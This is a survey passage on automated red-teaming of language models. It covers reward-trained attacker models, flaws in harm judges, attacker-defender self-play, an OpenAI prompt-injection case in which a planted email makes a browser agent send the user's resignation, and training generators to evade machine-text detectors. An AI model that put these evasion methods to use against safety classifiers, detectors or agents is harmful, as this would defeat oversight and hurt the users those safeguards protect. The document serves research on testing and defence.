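Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They trained the attacker model to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so that a slightly weaker prompt appears slightly less often instead of vanishing. The technique comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which researchers also use to design biological sequences. The reward for a prompt is

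R(x) = exp(E[log t(x, y)] / β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here t(x, y) is the classifier's probability that the exchange is toxic, averaged on a log scale over the target model's replies, and π₀(x) is the probability that the original model would write the prompt. A smaller β gives more weight to toxicity, and a smaller γ gives more weight to natural-sounding language.

If two equally natural prompts always get replies that score 0.9 and 0.8, an attacker model trained with β = 1 should write them in a ratio of 9 to 8. With β = 0.1, the scores are raised to the tenth power and the ratio becomes about 3.2 to 1. A model trained only to maximise the score would never write the second prompt.

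When γ = 1, this ideal is the same as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, π₀(x) · exp(r/β) up to scaling, with the average log score as r. The advantage must therefore come from how training approaches the ideal. Lee and colleagues minimise

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a single number learned along with the model. The expression is zero for every prompt only when π(x) = R(x)/Z. It applies to any prompt, including one that the current attacker model would hardly ever write, so training can reuse prompts from earlier in the run. If the attacker model has drifted away from an old success, the loss pushes that prompt's probability back up. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only fresh samples and can simply forget it.

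This was not enough against models with safety training, probably because so few prompts earned any reward. Llama Guard, a harm classifier from Meta that anyone can download, flagged the replies to only 11.57 percent of the prompts written for Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected the prompts that had scored well for both toxicity and naturalness during training, then taught a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate all of them equally. The success rate rose to 85.16 percent.

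Lee and colleagues also tried the prompts on ten other models. An attacker model trained by plain reinforcement learning had achieved the highest success rate against Gemma-2b-it, 98.45 percent, by writing nearly the same prompt every time. Its prompts worked 90.81 percent of the time on one other model and never on the remaining nine. The two-stage attacker model succeeded on all ten, at rates from 22.94 to 77.16 percent. When it was trained against Llama-2-7b-chat instead, 65 percent of its prompts worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not used in the training. A varied set of prompts is more likely to include some that work on an unfamiliar model, so variety helps attackers as well as testers.

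### A separate goal for each attack

In both of these methods, the attacker model chooses what kinds of harm to look for, but Beutel and colleagues assigned them. A language model generated thousands of goals, each with an instruction for the attacker model and a yes-or-no question for grading the reply. The reward for success was the average of the probability that a grading model answered yes to that question and the score from OpenAI's moderation model.

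The attacker model also attempted each goal several times and received a higher reward when an attempt differed from the earlier ones. Two attempts at the same goal have similar content, so a simple comparison would mostly measure the goal. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the directions in the embeddings that corresponded to the goals and compared what was left, which they call style. The reward for variety was 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt.

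They multiplied the rewards for success, variety and brevity so that an attacker model could not do well by pursuing only one. The table gives their results against GPT-4 Turbo. A higher variety score means the prompts differ more.

| Method | Success by moderation score | Success at assigned goal | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without reinforcement learning | 0.01 | not reported | 0.24 | 0.67 |
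| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonuses | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for style | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The prompts became more varied and succeeded somewhat less often, but they mostly did not pursue the goals given to the attacker models. Beutel and colleagues think the combined reward was hard to satisfy, so the models learned to optimize the moderation score instead. This was possible because the reward averaged the two scores, so a reply that the moderation model flagged with certainty earned half the maximum reward even if it was unrelated to the goal. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) instead multiplies the prompt's reward by a score for faithfulness to the goal, so an off-target prompt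 earns almost nothing.

The goals worked much better on prompt injections, instructions planted in a web page or other material to make a model do something its user did not request. No general classifier can grade these attacks, because the same action, such as adding a link, may be right for one user and wrong for another. The generated question was the only measure of success. The success rate rose from 0.02 without reinforcement learning to 0.32 with one attempt per goal and 0.42 with several, while variety fell only from 0.23 to about 0.20.

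### When the classifier is wrong

Beutel and colleagues used the moderation model to train and grade their attacker models. They acknowledge that an attacker model could therefore look successful by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target model.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues describe training their attacker model against Llama-2-7b-chat with a hate-speech classifier in place of Llama Guard. The attacker model learned to ask for things like violence against invented groups, and the target model refused. In the four exchanges they print, the hate-speech classifier scored these refusals from 0.72 to 0.96, while Llama Guard scored none of them above 0.02. The hate-speech classifier was probably reacting to the request, like Lenin and colleagues' early classifier, and the refusals repeat much of the request's wording.

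The remedies for lost variety do not stop an attacker model from exploiting the classifier's false positives. A model that samples in proportion to reward will sample false positives in proportion to their scores, and one with a novelty bonus gets extra reward for finding new kinds of false positive. Lee and colleagues saw the same problem with plain reinforcement learning and with novelty bonuses.

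Hong and colleagues had used that same hate-speech classifier in their experiments, which casts doubt on the 196 prompts they found for Llama-2-7b-chat. They print four of the replies, which a second classifier gave toxicity scores between 51 and 94 percent. All four are confused but polite, and none contains abuse. The highest-scoring reply explains that a language model cannot become a doctor. Another would be demeaning if taken literally, because it denies that a certain kind of cook has any personal life. Four examples are too few to show how many of the 196 were errors, but when Lee and colleagues ran the novelty method against the same target model with Llama Guard as the reward, it found no toxic replies.

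Casper and colleagues argue that testers should build the classifier from the target model's own output. They sampled a wide range of text from the model, had people label it, and then trained a classifier and an attacker model. For an experiment on false statements by GPT-3, contractors labelled 20,000 of its sentences as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained a second classifier on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims.

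In the CREAK version, the classifier rated 95 percent of GPT-3's completions false, but the completions did not tend to be untrue. Many were violent or toxic fragments that made no claim, and the classifier could label them only "true" or "false." A classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels instead of human ones failed in a similar way.

With the contractors' labels, the classifier labelled 74 percent of completions false, up from 30 percent before training, and the completions were mainly about American politics. This evidence is better but still imperfect, because the 74 percent again comes from the classifier itself and many of the printed examples are garbled.

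Test accuracy would have favoured the classifier that was worse for training the attacker. On held-out examples from its own data, the CREAK classifier recognised 75 percent of false statements. The classifier built from GPT-3's output, tested on its own held-out examples, recognised only 44 percent of false statements and 19 percent of those labelled "neither". The figures are not directly comparable because the tests used different data. An attacker model produces text very different from the test data, and the "neither" category made nonsense less rewarding even though the classifier often failed to recognise it.

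Perez and colleagues recommended that people or other classifiers check a flawed classifier's positives. This catches false positives after training, but the attacker model's training on them is still wasted. False negatives are worse, because the attacker model gets no reward for harm that the classifier misses, so training doesn't push it to find more.

### Refusal is the wrong thing to measure

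Some judges count an attack as successful whenever the target model does not refuse, even if its answer is useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. (A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training.) An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43 percent of the time. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent.

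Five people rated 1,361 replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), and automated judges were then compared with the median rating. A judge's bias is its average score minus the average human score.

| Judge | Bias |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 |
| Language model asked whether the target refused | +0.354 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the reply is | +0.208 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 |
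| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 |
| StrongREJECT, with a general language model | +0.012 |
| StrongREJECT, as a small trained model | −0.023 |

The StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal a score of 0. For any other response, it averages two ratings between 0 and 1, one for how specific the response is and one for how convincing it is. A rambling reply rated 0.1 and 0.2 therefore scores 0.15, whereas a search for refusal phrases would give it the maximum score.

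Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and found that the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make its answers worse. The same jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusal therefore systematically overcounts successful jailbreaks, because it ignores the drop in answer quality. Using such a judge as a training reward would favour prompts that confuse the target model so badly that the model neither refuses nor helps.

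OpenAI's moderation service has a different limitation, which is that it checks for prohibited content rather than useful help with a harmful task. On replies that people considered at least partly harmful, its verdicts differed from theirs by 0.761 on average, so it missed most of the harm. A high success rate by moderation score, like those Beutel and colleagues report, shows that the target model produced text the service flags, but it is much weaker evidence that the text would help anyone do harm.

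*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six newer judges with human labels, running all six on the same underlying language model, and still found substantial differences between them. Judges that asked for a single overall verdict did worse than StrongREJECT and another judge that breaks the decision into parts. The hardest cases were again replies that neither refuse nor clearly comply. All these comparisons use existing attacks. A judge with little bias on those attacks may do worse as a reward, because training favors attacks that exploit its mistakes.

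Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia encountered several such mistakes while testing the safeguards of a financial chatbot. Some apparent successes occurred because a safeguard was temporarily unavailable or let messages through when it failed. Others were refusals that the judge scored as successes. The judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, also sometimes counted an attack as successful when the reply broke a different rule from the one under attack. The researchers confirmed such errors by reviewing cases themselves, but their review does not show how common the errors are.

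They now treat an empty reply or an unreadable score as a failed attack and leave it out of training. When an attack is meant to get a particular piece of personal data past a detector, they also check that the prompt contains the data, because an attacker model could otherwise "evade" the detector by leaving it out. Liu and colleagues caution that a judge's error does not prove the attacker model learned to exploit it. Some errors are noise, and only a rise in their frequency during training would suggest exploitation.

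### Public classifiers as rewards

Outsiders can use most of the classifiers in this research. For example, *Red-TTT* (2026) takes its main reward from the published HarmBench classifier, and *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains an attacker model against Llama Guard 4. By contrast, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), by Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, uses no harm classifier.

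| Work | Main source of reward | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Classifier based on Gopher | In-house, trained on public data |
| Srivastava and colleagues | ParlAI classifier | Anyone can download it |
| Casper and colleagues | Classifiers trained for each experiment | Code and the GPT-3 labels are public |
| Hong and colleagues | Hate-speech classifier | Anyone can download it |
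| Lee and colleagues | The same hate-speech classifier, or Llama Guard | Anyone can download them |
| Beutel and colleagues | OpenAI's moderation model and generated questions | OpenAI offers moderation scores as a free service |
| *Red-TTT* | HarmBench classifier | Anyone can download it |
| *RL-ATTACK* | Llama Guard 4 | Anyone can download it |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Language model with generated grading criteria | Anyone can download the judge models |
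| Liu and colleagues | Several, including Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 is a commercial service |

Casper and colleagues object that if a ready-made classifier can already recognise the harmful replies, the developer could use it to block them, and the attacker model adds little. Lee and colleagues recommend such filtering as a defence against misuse of their own method. Hong and colleagues reply that filtering takes a lot of compute, since the model may have to generate several replies before one passes, and perhaps none will. That reply is weak where a service can return a standard refusal instead. A better reason for training attacker models is that developers can use the attacker's prompts to fix the target model, which also protects people who run it without a filter.

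The objection also limits what an outsider gains from a public harm classifier. An attacker model rewarded for replies that the classifier flags learns to elicit replies that the classifier can catch. Its prompts threaten systems that do not screen replies or that screen them with something weaker. To get past the classifier, an attacker needs a reward that rises when the classifier mistakes harmful text for safe text. *RL-ATTACK* uses such a reward. Its attacker model alters prompts to lower Llama Guard 4's confidence in the correct label. The researchers test only afterwards whether the altered prompts also work on language models. The classifier stands in for the target model because it takes fewer resources to query, and its role is much closer to that of a content detector that a generator is trained to evade.

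Another objection to harm classifiers, from Padmakumar and colleagues, is that they cover too little. An attacker model rewarded by one might learn only to provoke profanity, and most such classifiers were trained on few examples of newer problems, such as a model leaking data through a web link. Padmakumar and colleagues instead had a large language model write grading criteria for each goal, which a judge model applied during training. They trained their attacker model, Qwen3-8B, against three open models, including Gemma 3. All three are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how such an attacker would fare against those.

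Their test is stricter than most, though. They measured success on goals the attacker model had not seen in training, using separate detectors from garak, a public tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Training still improved the attacker model's results. Those detectors were not part of the reward, so the attacker model cannot have learned their particular mistakes from it, and the improvement is harder to attribute to a judge that was easy to fool.

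## Training the attacker and the defender together

An attacker model trained against a fixed target model can keep earning reward from the first weakness it finds. If the developer retrains the target model to resist attacks on that weakness, those attacks stop earning reward and the attacker model has to find other weaknesses. This loop resembles a generative adversarial network, except that a GAN's discriminator both updates and supplies the reward. In most red-teaming loops, the target model updates while the harm classifier that supplies the reward stays fixed, so the classifier's mistakes remain.

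### Retraining the target model between rounds

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) builds on the method of Lee and colleagues, which samples prompts in proportion to their reward. In each round, the attacker model writes prompts, the target model replies, and Llama Guard 2, a public harm classifier, scores the exchanges. Prompts that score above a threshold go into a growing collection. After a set number of steps, the target model writes a refusal for every collected prompt and trains on these pairs. The researchers then reset the attacker model to its starting weights, clear its stored prompts and start the next round against the retrained target.

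This redirects the attacker model because, ideally, it writes a prompt with a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(s/β), where s is the average harm score of the replies. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the original model is equally likely to write two prompts, which score 0.9 and 0.6. The trained attacker model writes the first about 20 times as often as the second. If retraining cuts the first score to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.6, the next attacker model writes the second about 245 times as often as the first, even without a novelty bonus.

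The baseline used the same method and number of reward queries as Active Attacks but kept the target model fixed. Yun and colleagues trained one copy of the target model to refuse the baseline's prompts and another to refuse those from Active Attacks, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time and the baseline 0.07 percent. Yun and colleagues report this as a more than 400-fold gain, but each figure comes from a different copy, so the ratio reflects both a better attack and a better defence.

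A second test measured defence alone, using prompts from the various attack methods. Averaged over four small target models, 39.59 percent of attacks failed without extra training, 91.00 percent after training on the baseline's prompts and 99.71 percent after training on Active Attacks prompts. The Active Attacks prompts also helped larger models. Llama-3.3-70B resisted 99.28 percent of attacks after training on prompts found by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 70.51 percent after training on the baseline's prompts. Llama Guard 2 both supplied the reward and judged these tests, so harm that it misses would not appear in the results.

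Embedding similarity, a common measure of variety, overstated how varied the baseline's prompts were. The three that the paper prints all ask how to find where someone lives. Yun and colleagues therefore also compared the harm categories that Llama Guard 2 assigned to the prompts. By that measure, variety rose for five rounds and then levelled off. Retraining the target model added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours and 34 minutes.

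The retrained target model kept its scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The most likely side effect of training on refusals is that the model also refuses harmless questions, which none of those tests measures. One of the printed attack prompts asks whether it is wrong to dislike someone of another race, which a good chatbot should answer. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless answer, this loop teaches the target model to refuse the question. The attacker model then stops earning reward for that false positive, but the target model becomes less useful.

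### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, added a penalty for unnecessary refusals to the reward. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to judge. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without access to the attacker's reasoning. WildGuard, a public harm classifier, predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

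The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns reward for drawing out a harmful reply or for making a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it. A defender that refuses everything therefore loses whenever the request is harmless. The attacker also earns reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Both roles train on each new batch of exchanges, so the defender adapts to new attacks much sooner than in Active Attacks.

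The researchers prove a safety guarantee for a simplified version of this game, in which a plain refusal scores 0 and an unsafe reply scores below 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The defender's average score must then be at least 0, because it could get 0 by refusing everything. The defender can't score below 0 on any single prompt either, because the attacker would switch to writing only that prompt and bring the average below 0. Every reply is therefore safe at equilibrium, but only by the classifier's standard, and the researchers acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

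One study compared self-play with training only the attacker against a fixed defender and training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each kind of attacker into 35 known strategies. The attacker trained alone used a single strategy 86.3 percent of the time, while the most common strategy in self-play accounted for 29.8 percent. The attacker trained alone also preserved the type of the original request only about 60 percent of the time.

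The table gives results for the defender, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. For both trained versions, the training data also included ordinary conversations. The first four rows show how often harmful prompts succeeded, in percent, and the last shows how often the model answered harmless prompts that looked harmful.

| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
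| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN, a set of known jailbreaks | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.9 |

Self-play helped on three of the four sets of attacks but slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Without the ordinary conversations, self-play cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2 percent, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.91 to 20.99 percent.

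These are fixed collections of prompts, and attacks that adapt to the target model are a harder test. Self-play cut the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. It cut the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation, only from 76 to 66 percent, possibly because self-play had trained the defender on single requests. Judges other than WildGuard scored both tests, so the improvements are unlikely to come only from learning WildGuard's mistakes.

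### Retraining the harm classifier itself

In the loop that Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, describe, the harm classifier updates as well. They wanted a small classifier, DuoGuard, that works in English, French, German and Spanish, but 81.4 percent of their roughly two million labelled examples were in English. A generator rewrites these examples in a chosen language and tries to make the classifier misjudge them. The objective is

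min_C max_G E[−log C(y|x)] − β · KL(G ‖ G₀)

where x is a rewritten text, y is its correct label and C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier C gives to that label. G is the generator and G₀ its original version. The generator's reward is the classifier's loss. A text earns about 0.1 if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1.

In practice, Deng and colleagues add misclassified texts to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch. They train the generator with DPO, using misclassified texts as the preferred outputs and correctly classified texts as the rejected ones. This is much closer to a GAN than the loops that retrain only the target model, although the classifier separates harmful from harmless text and the generator writes both kinds. They prove that the two sides converge to an equilibrium for a suitable β. Like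 Goodfellow and colleagues' proof for GANs, theirs applies to probability distributions rather than the weights that training adjusts.

The loop gives each new text the label of the example it came from, which avoids paying people to label it. This works only if the label is still correct after rewriting. Otherwise, a generator could earn reward by turning a harmful example into a harmless one, because the classifier's correct answer would count as an error. To limit such problems, Deng and colleagues use separate instructions for safe and unsafe examples and filter the results.

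DuoGuard, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion. Much of the lead comes from one benchmark, RTP-LX, where DuoGuard scored 91.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 48.5. Without RTP-LX, the averages are 71.6 and 66.4, and Llama Guard 3 is better on two of the remaining five benchmarks.

The classifier improved substantially in the other three languages after the first round, especially in Spanish and German. But only 13 percent of the texts generated in that round were in English, so the classifier also received far more examples in the other three languages. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the adversarial training and how much from the additional data.

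### A text detector trained against a paraphraser

*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) applied the same idea to a content detector. A frozen language model first generates machine text by continuing passages from human web pages. A second model, the paraphraser, rewrites this text, and its reward is the detector's estimated probability that a human wrote the result. After the paraphraser is updated with PPO, the detector trains on human text, the original machine text and the paraphrases. The two models alternate updates until the detector stops improving on validation texts.

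Hu and colleagues tested the detector on four text collections, with machine text from eight language models. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used in training, paraphrase the machine text. The table gives average AUROCs for RADAR and some of the detectors they compared it with.

| Detector | Original machine text | RADAR's paraphraser | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
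| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR was slightly worse than the best detectors on unparaphrased machine text but far better on paraphrases. RADAR's detector recognised the output of its own paraphraser more easily than the original text, so it was ahead of the paraphraser when training ended.

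The paraphraser still lowered the AUROC of other detectors, even though it had trained only against RADAR. Log rank and DetectGPT, which rely on a language model's word probabilities, usually ranked its output as more human than real human text. But entropy, which measures how unpredictable a text's words are, became much better at spotting it. The paraphraser seems to have replaced some signs of machine writing with others. Hu and colleagues do not give these figures for the paraphraser before training, so the table does not show how much of the effect came from the loop. They do report that GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the trained paraphraser's rewrites more highly than those of the model it started from.

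RADAR did less well in later tests. One used RAID, a benchmark with more than 6 million generated texts. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had found that simple attacks and unfamiliar language models easily fooled existing detectors. *WaveDetect* reports that RADAR had an AUROC of 0.83 on RAID's test set and averaged between 0.73 and 0.79 on successive versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Its results changed little from one version to the next, whereas an older RoBERTa detector's AUROC varied by as much as 0.55 between versions of Gemini.

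Perrone and Romano (2026) tested several kinds of rewriting separately in *ARB*. The table shows the share of texts each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Text | RADAR | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 66.8% | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| Written by a language model, then rewritten by the same model | 64.6% | 83.0% | 78.3% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a language model | 12.2% | 15.1% | 30.8% |

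RADAR's performance fell the least when a model rewrote its own text, which is close to the problem RADAR had trained on, but it still caught fewer of those texts than the other two detectors. It missed most human text that a model had rewritten. Hu and colleagues reported that RADAR remained effective on such text, but they tested news articles rewritten by one model, while Perrone and Romano used three kinds of writing and four models. Some users would not want a detector to flag human text that a model has rewritten, since a person supplied the content.

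The rewriting in those tests was not designed to evade detection. Perrone and Romano cite an attack that cut RADAR's accuracy from 90.0 to 45.4 percent by choosing paraphrases to lower a detector's score. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a new paraphraser trained with the published RADAR detector as a fixed reward evaded it most of the time. RADAR had trained against one fairly small paraphraser, and it stopped adapting when training ended. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) describes a later detector, GREATER, that also trains alongside an adversary, and notes that this typically makes training more expensive.

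### OpenAI's internal attackers

AI companies also run such loops on their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model, trained with reinforcement learning, that looks for prompt injections against the agent in the Atlas browser. The agent can read web pages and emails and act for the user. During an attack, the attacker can test ideas on a simulated copy of the agent and see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

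According to OpenAI, the attacker model found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, and it could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The post shows that the loop found real weaknesses, but it gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

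In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a more general internal attacker (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models*, 2026). OpenAI trained it alongside a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 percent of test scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. SiliconANGLE notes that GPT-Red can run far more attacks than a human team, so the gap may partly reflect the number of attempts.

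OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often on a benchmark of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. This is the clearest published sign that such a loop can help a leading commercial model, although the two models probably differed in other ways.

### Keeping or releasing the attacker

A developer that controls both the attacker and the defender has large advantages over an outside attacker. It can retrain the defender as soon as an attack succeeds, and it can train its own attacker on information that outsiders lack, such as the Atlas agent's private reasoning. OpenAI also counts its computing power and knowledge of its own defences as advantages. These advantages are greatest for a hosted product, where one update reaches every user. Between updates, though, outsiders can train against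 a fixed defender. Old versions of downloaded software can stay in use indefinitely.

The loop also produces a stronger attacker, which could leak or be copied. Its attacks may still work on models that haven't been retrained against them, as many of Lee and colleagues' prompts did on GPT-4o. Liu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people could use Self-RedTeam's attacks against less secure models.

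Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) released their code for *StealthRL* and a trained paraphraser that evades text detectors. They trained the paraphraser against fixed detectors rather than training both together.

| Project | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Code for training an attacker |
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | Code, with a planned release of trained models to users who accept conditions |
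| Deng and colleagues | Code and the trained classifiers |
| Hu and colleagues | The trained detector and online demonstrations of it |
| Ranganath and Ramesh | Code and a trained attacker |
| OpenAI | Descriptions and selected results; the attackers are internal |

Self-play makes it difficult to release the defender alone, because the same weights contain the attacker. Liu, Jiang and colleagues suggest system instructions that block the attacker role, a classifier that monitors the model's inputs and outputs, and an agreement that users must accept before downloading. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the instructions and the classifier, so the main protection would be the agreement, which depends on users complying with it.

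Withholding a trained attacker also does less good when the code is public, because others can train their own. A run of Active Attacks takes about a day with a small attacker model. However, those attackers were trained against models with at most 7 billion parameters, and are probably much less dangerous to leading systems than a leaked GPT-Red would be. OpenAI therefore has a stronger reason for secrecy than the academic groups, and more of what it has is hard for outsiders to reproduce. But this secrecy prevents outside researchers from using GPT-Red to test other companies' models or checking OpenAI's results.

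## Training language models against machine-text detectors

Someone trying to evade a text detector usually controls the generator but not the detector, and receives only a score for each text they submit. Several research groups have measured how well generators trained on these scores evade the detector, and whether their text also evades detectors not used in training.

### Ranking pairs and rewarding single texts

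The first approach uses the detector to choose the preferred text in each pair for DPO training. Only the order of the detector's scores matters, so human scores of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same pair as 0.99 and 0.01. Let m be β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. The size of each update is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, and about 0.12 once m reaches 2, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

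The second approach is reinforcement learning on single texts, with a reward such as 1 − d, where d is the detector's estimate of the probability that a text is machine-written. The detector scores new text throughout training, so the reward is always based on the generator's current output. Pairs need scoring only once, but they contain text the generator wrote before training.

Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2023), in *How well can machine-generated texts be identified*, took the second approach with small models that wrote tweets. They trained a classifier on each model's output, then used its score to reward that model. The classifiers' F1 scores fell from at least 0.929 to at most 0.146. Rewarding only the classifier's score produced disconnected fragments, so the researchers added penalties for bad grammar, repeated words and other tricks they had noticed in trial runs. They tested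 each generator only against the classifier that had rewarded it, so the results don't show whether it could also evade other classifiers.

### The founding study

Nicks and colleagues trained their generator on preference pairs because direct rewards had worked much worse for them. The generator, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, wrote continuations of web page openings. The main detector was RoBERTa-large, a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2 text.

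Training lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63, while the model's perplexity on human web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. For each detector, the researchers tried three strengths of KL penalty and reported the most evasive model whose perplexity rose by no more than 1. The table from a related experiment shows the trade-off between evasion and text quality, and its last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the trained model's text more fluent and coherent than the original model's.

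| KL penalty | AUROC of RoBERTa-large | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.84 | 8.7 | n/a |
| Strong | 0.71 | 8.9 | 54.6% |
| Medium | 0.62 | 9.0 | 52.1% |
| Weak | 0.28 | 11.7 | 41.1% |

Human judges were less favourable than GPT-4 towards a model trained against Originality.ai, a commercial detector. Paid judges compared 182 pairs of texts from this model and the original, and preferred the original in 61 percent of judgements. The damage was modest, since the two judges of each pair disagreed 40 percent of the time. Perplexity can miss this kind of damage because it measures how well a model predicts human text rather than the quality of the text it writes.

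Longer texts are normally easier to detect. Doubling the length raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on the original model's text, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on the trained model's. The method also worked on essays by the chat version of Llama-2. Training on essays cut the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.26, and training on ChatGPT's answers to general instructions, with no essays, cut it to 0.43. An evader could therefore reuse one set of scored pairs for another model and another kind of writing.

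Nicks and colleagues conclude that fewer than 10,000 queries to a detector are enough to train a model against it, which would typically cost under $150 at the prices of the commercial services they studied. They based this on an experiment with RoBERTa-large, which anyone can run for free. To train models against commercial detectors, they used up to 10,000 pairs, or about 20,000 queries, but they still estimate that the whole process costs a few hundred dollars.

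The researchers also ran a second round of training in a test modelled on a creative writing class. Zephyr, a small chat model, wrote stories, and the detector Originality used a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of human ones. Originality caught 89 percent of Zephyr's stories before training and 32 percent after training on pairs written by GPT-4. The trained model then wrote new pairs, which the researchers scored with the same detector and used to train it again. After that, Originality caught 23 percent. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.85 in the first round and to 0.71 in the second, a larger drop even though the catch rate fell less.

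The second round used new pairs but kept the same detector, which is like training a generative adversarial network (GAN) without ever updating the discriminator. The paper compares its method to one round of generator improvement. This comparison fits GPT-2 best, because RoBERTa-large had been trained to recognise GPT-2's text. Llama-2 came later, so the detector had not been trained on its output. Schneider and colleagues' experiment is closer to a GAN in this respect, because each classifier had been trained on the output of the generator it then rewarded.

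### Which detectors the evasion carries over to

Nicks and colleagues tested each trained model on detectors that had not supplied its reward. The table's columns show how well RoBERTa-large and four commercial detectors recognised each model's text, measured by AUROC. Each row after the first shows a model trained against a different detector.

| Model trained against | RoBERTa-large | GPTZero | Winston | Originality | Sapling | Median |
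|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| GPTZero | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Winston | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
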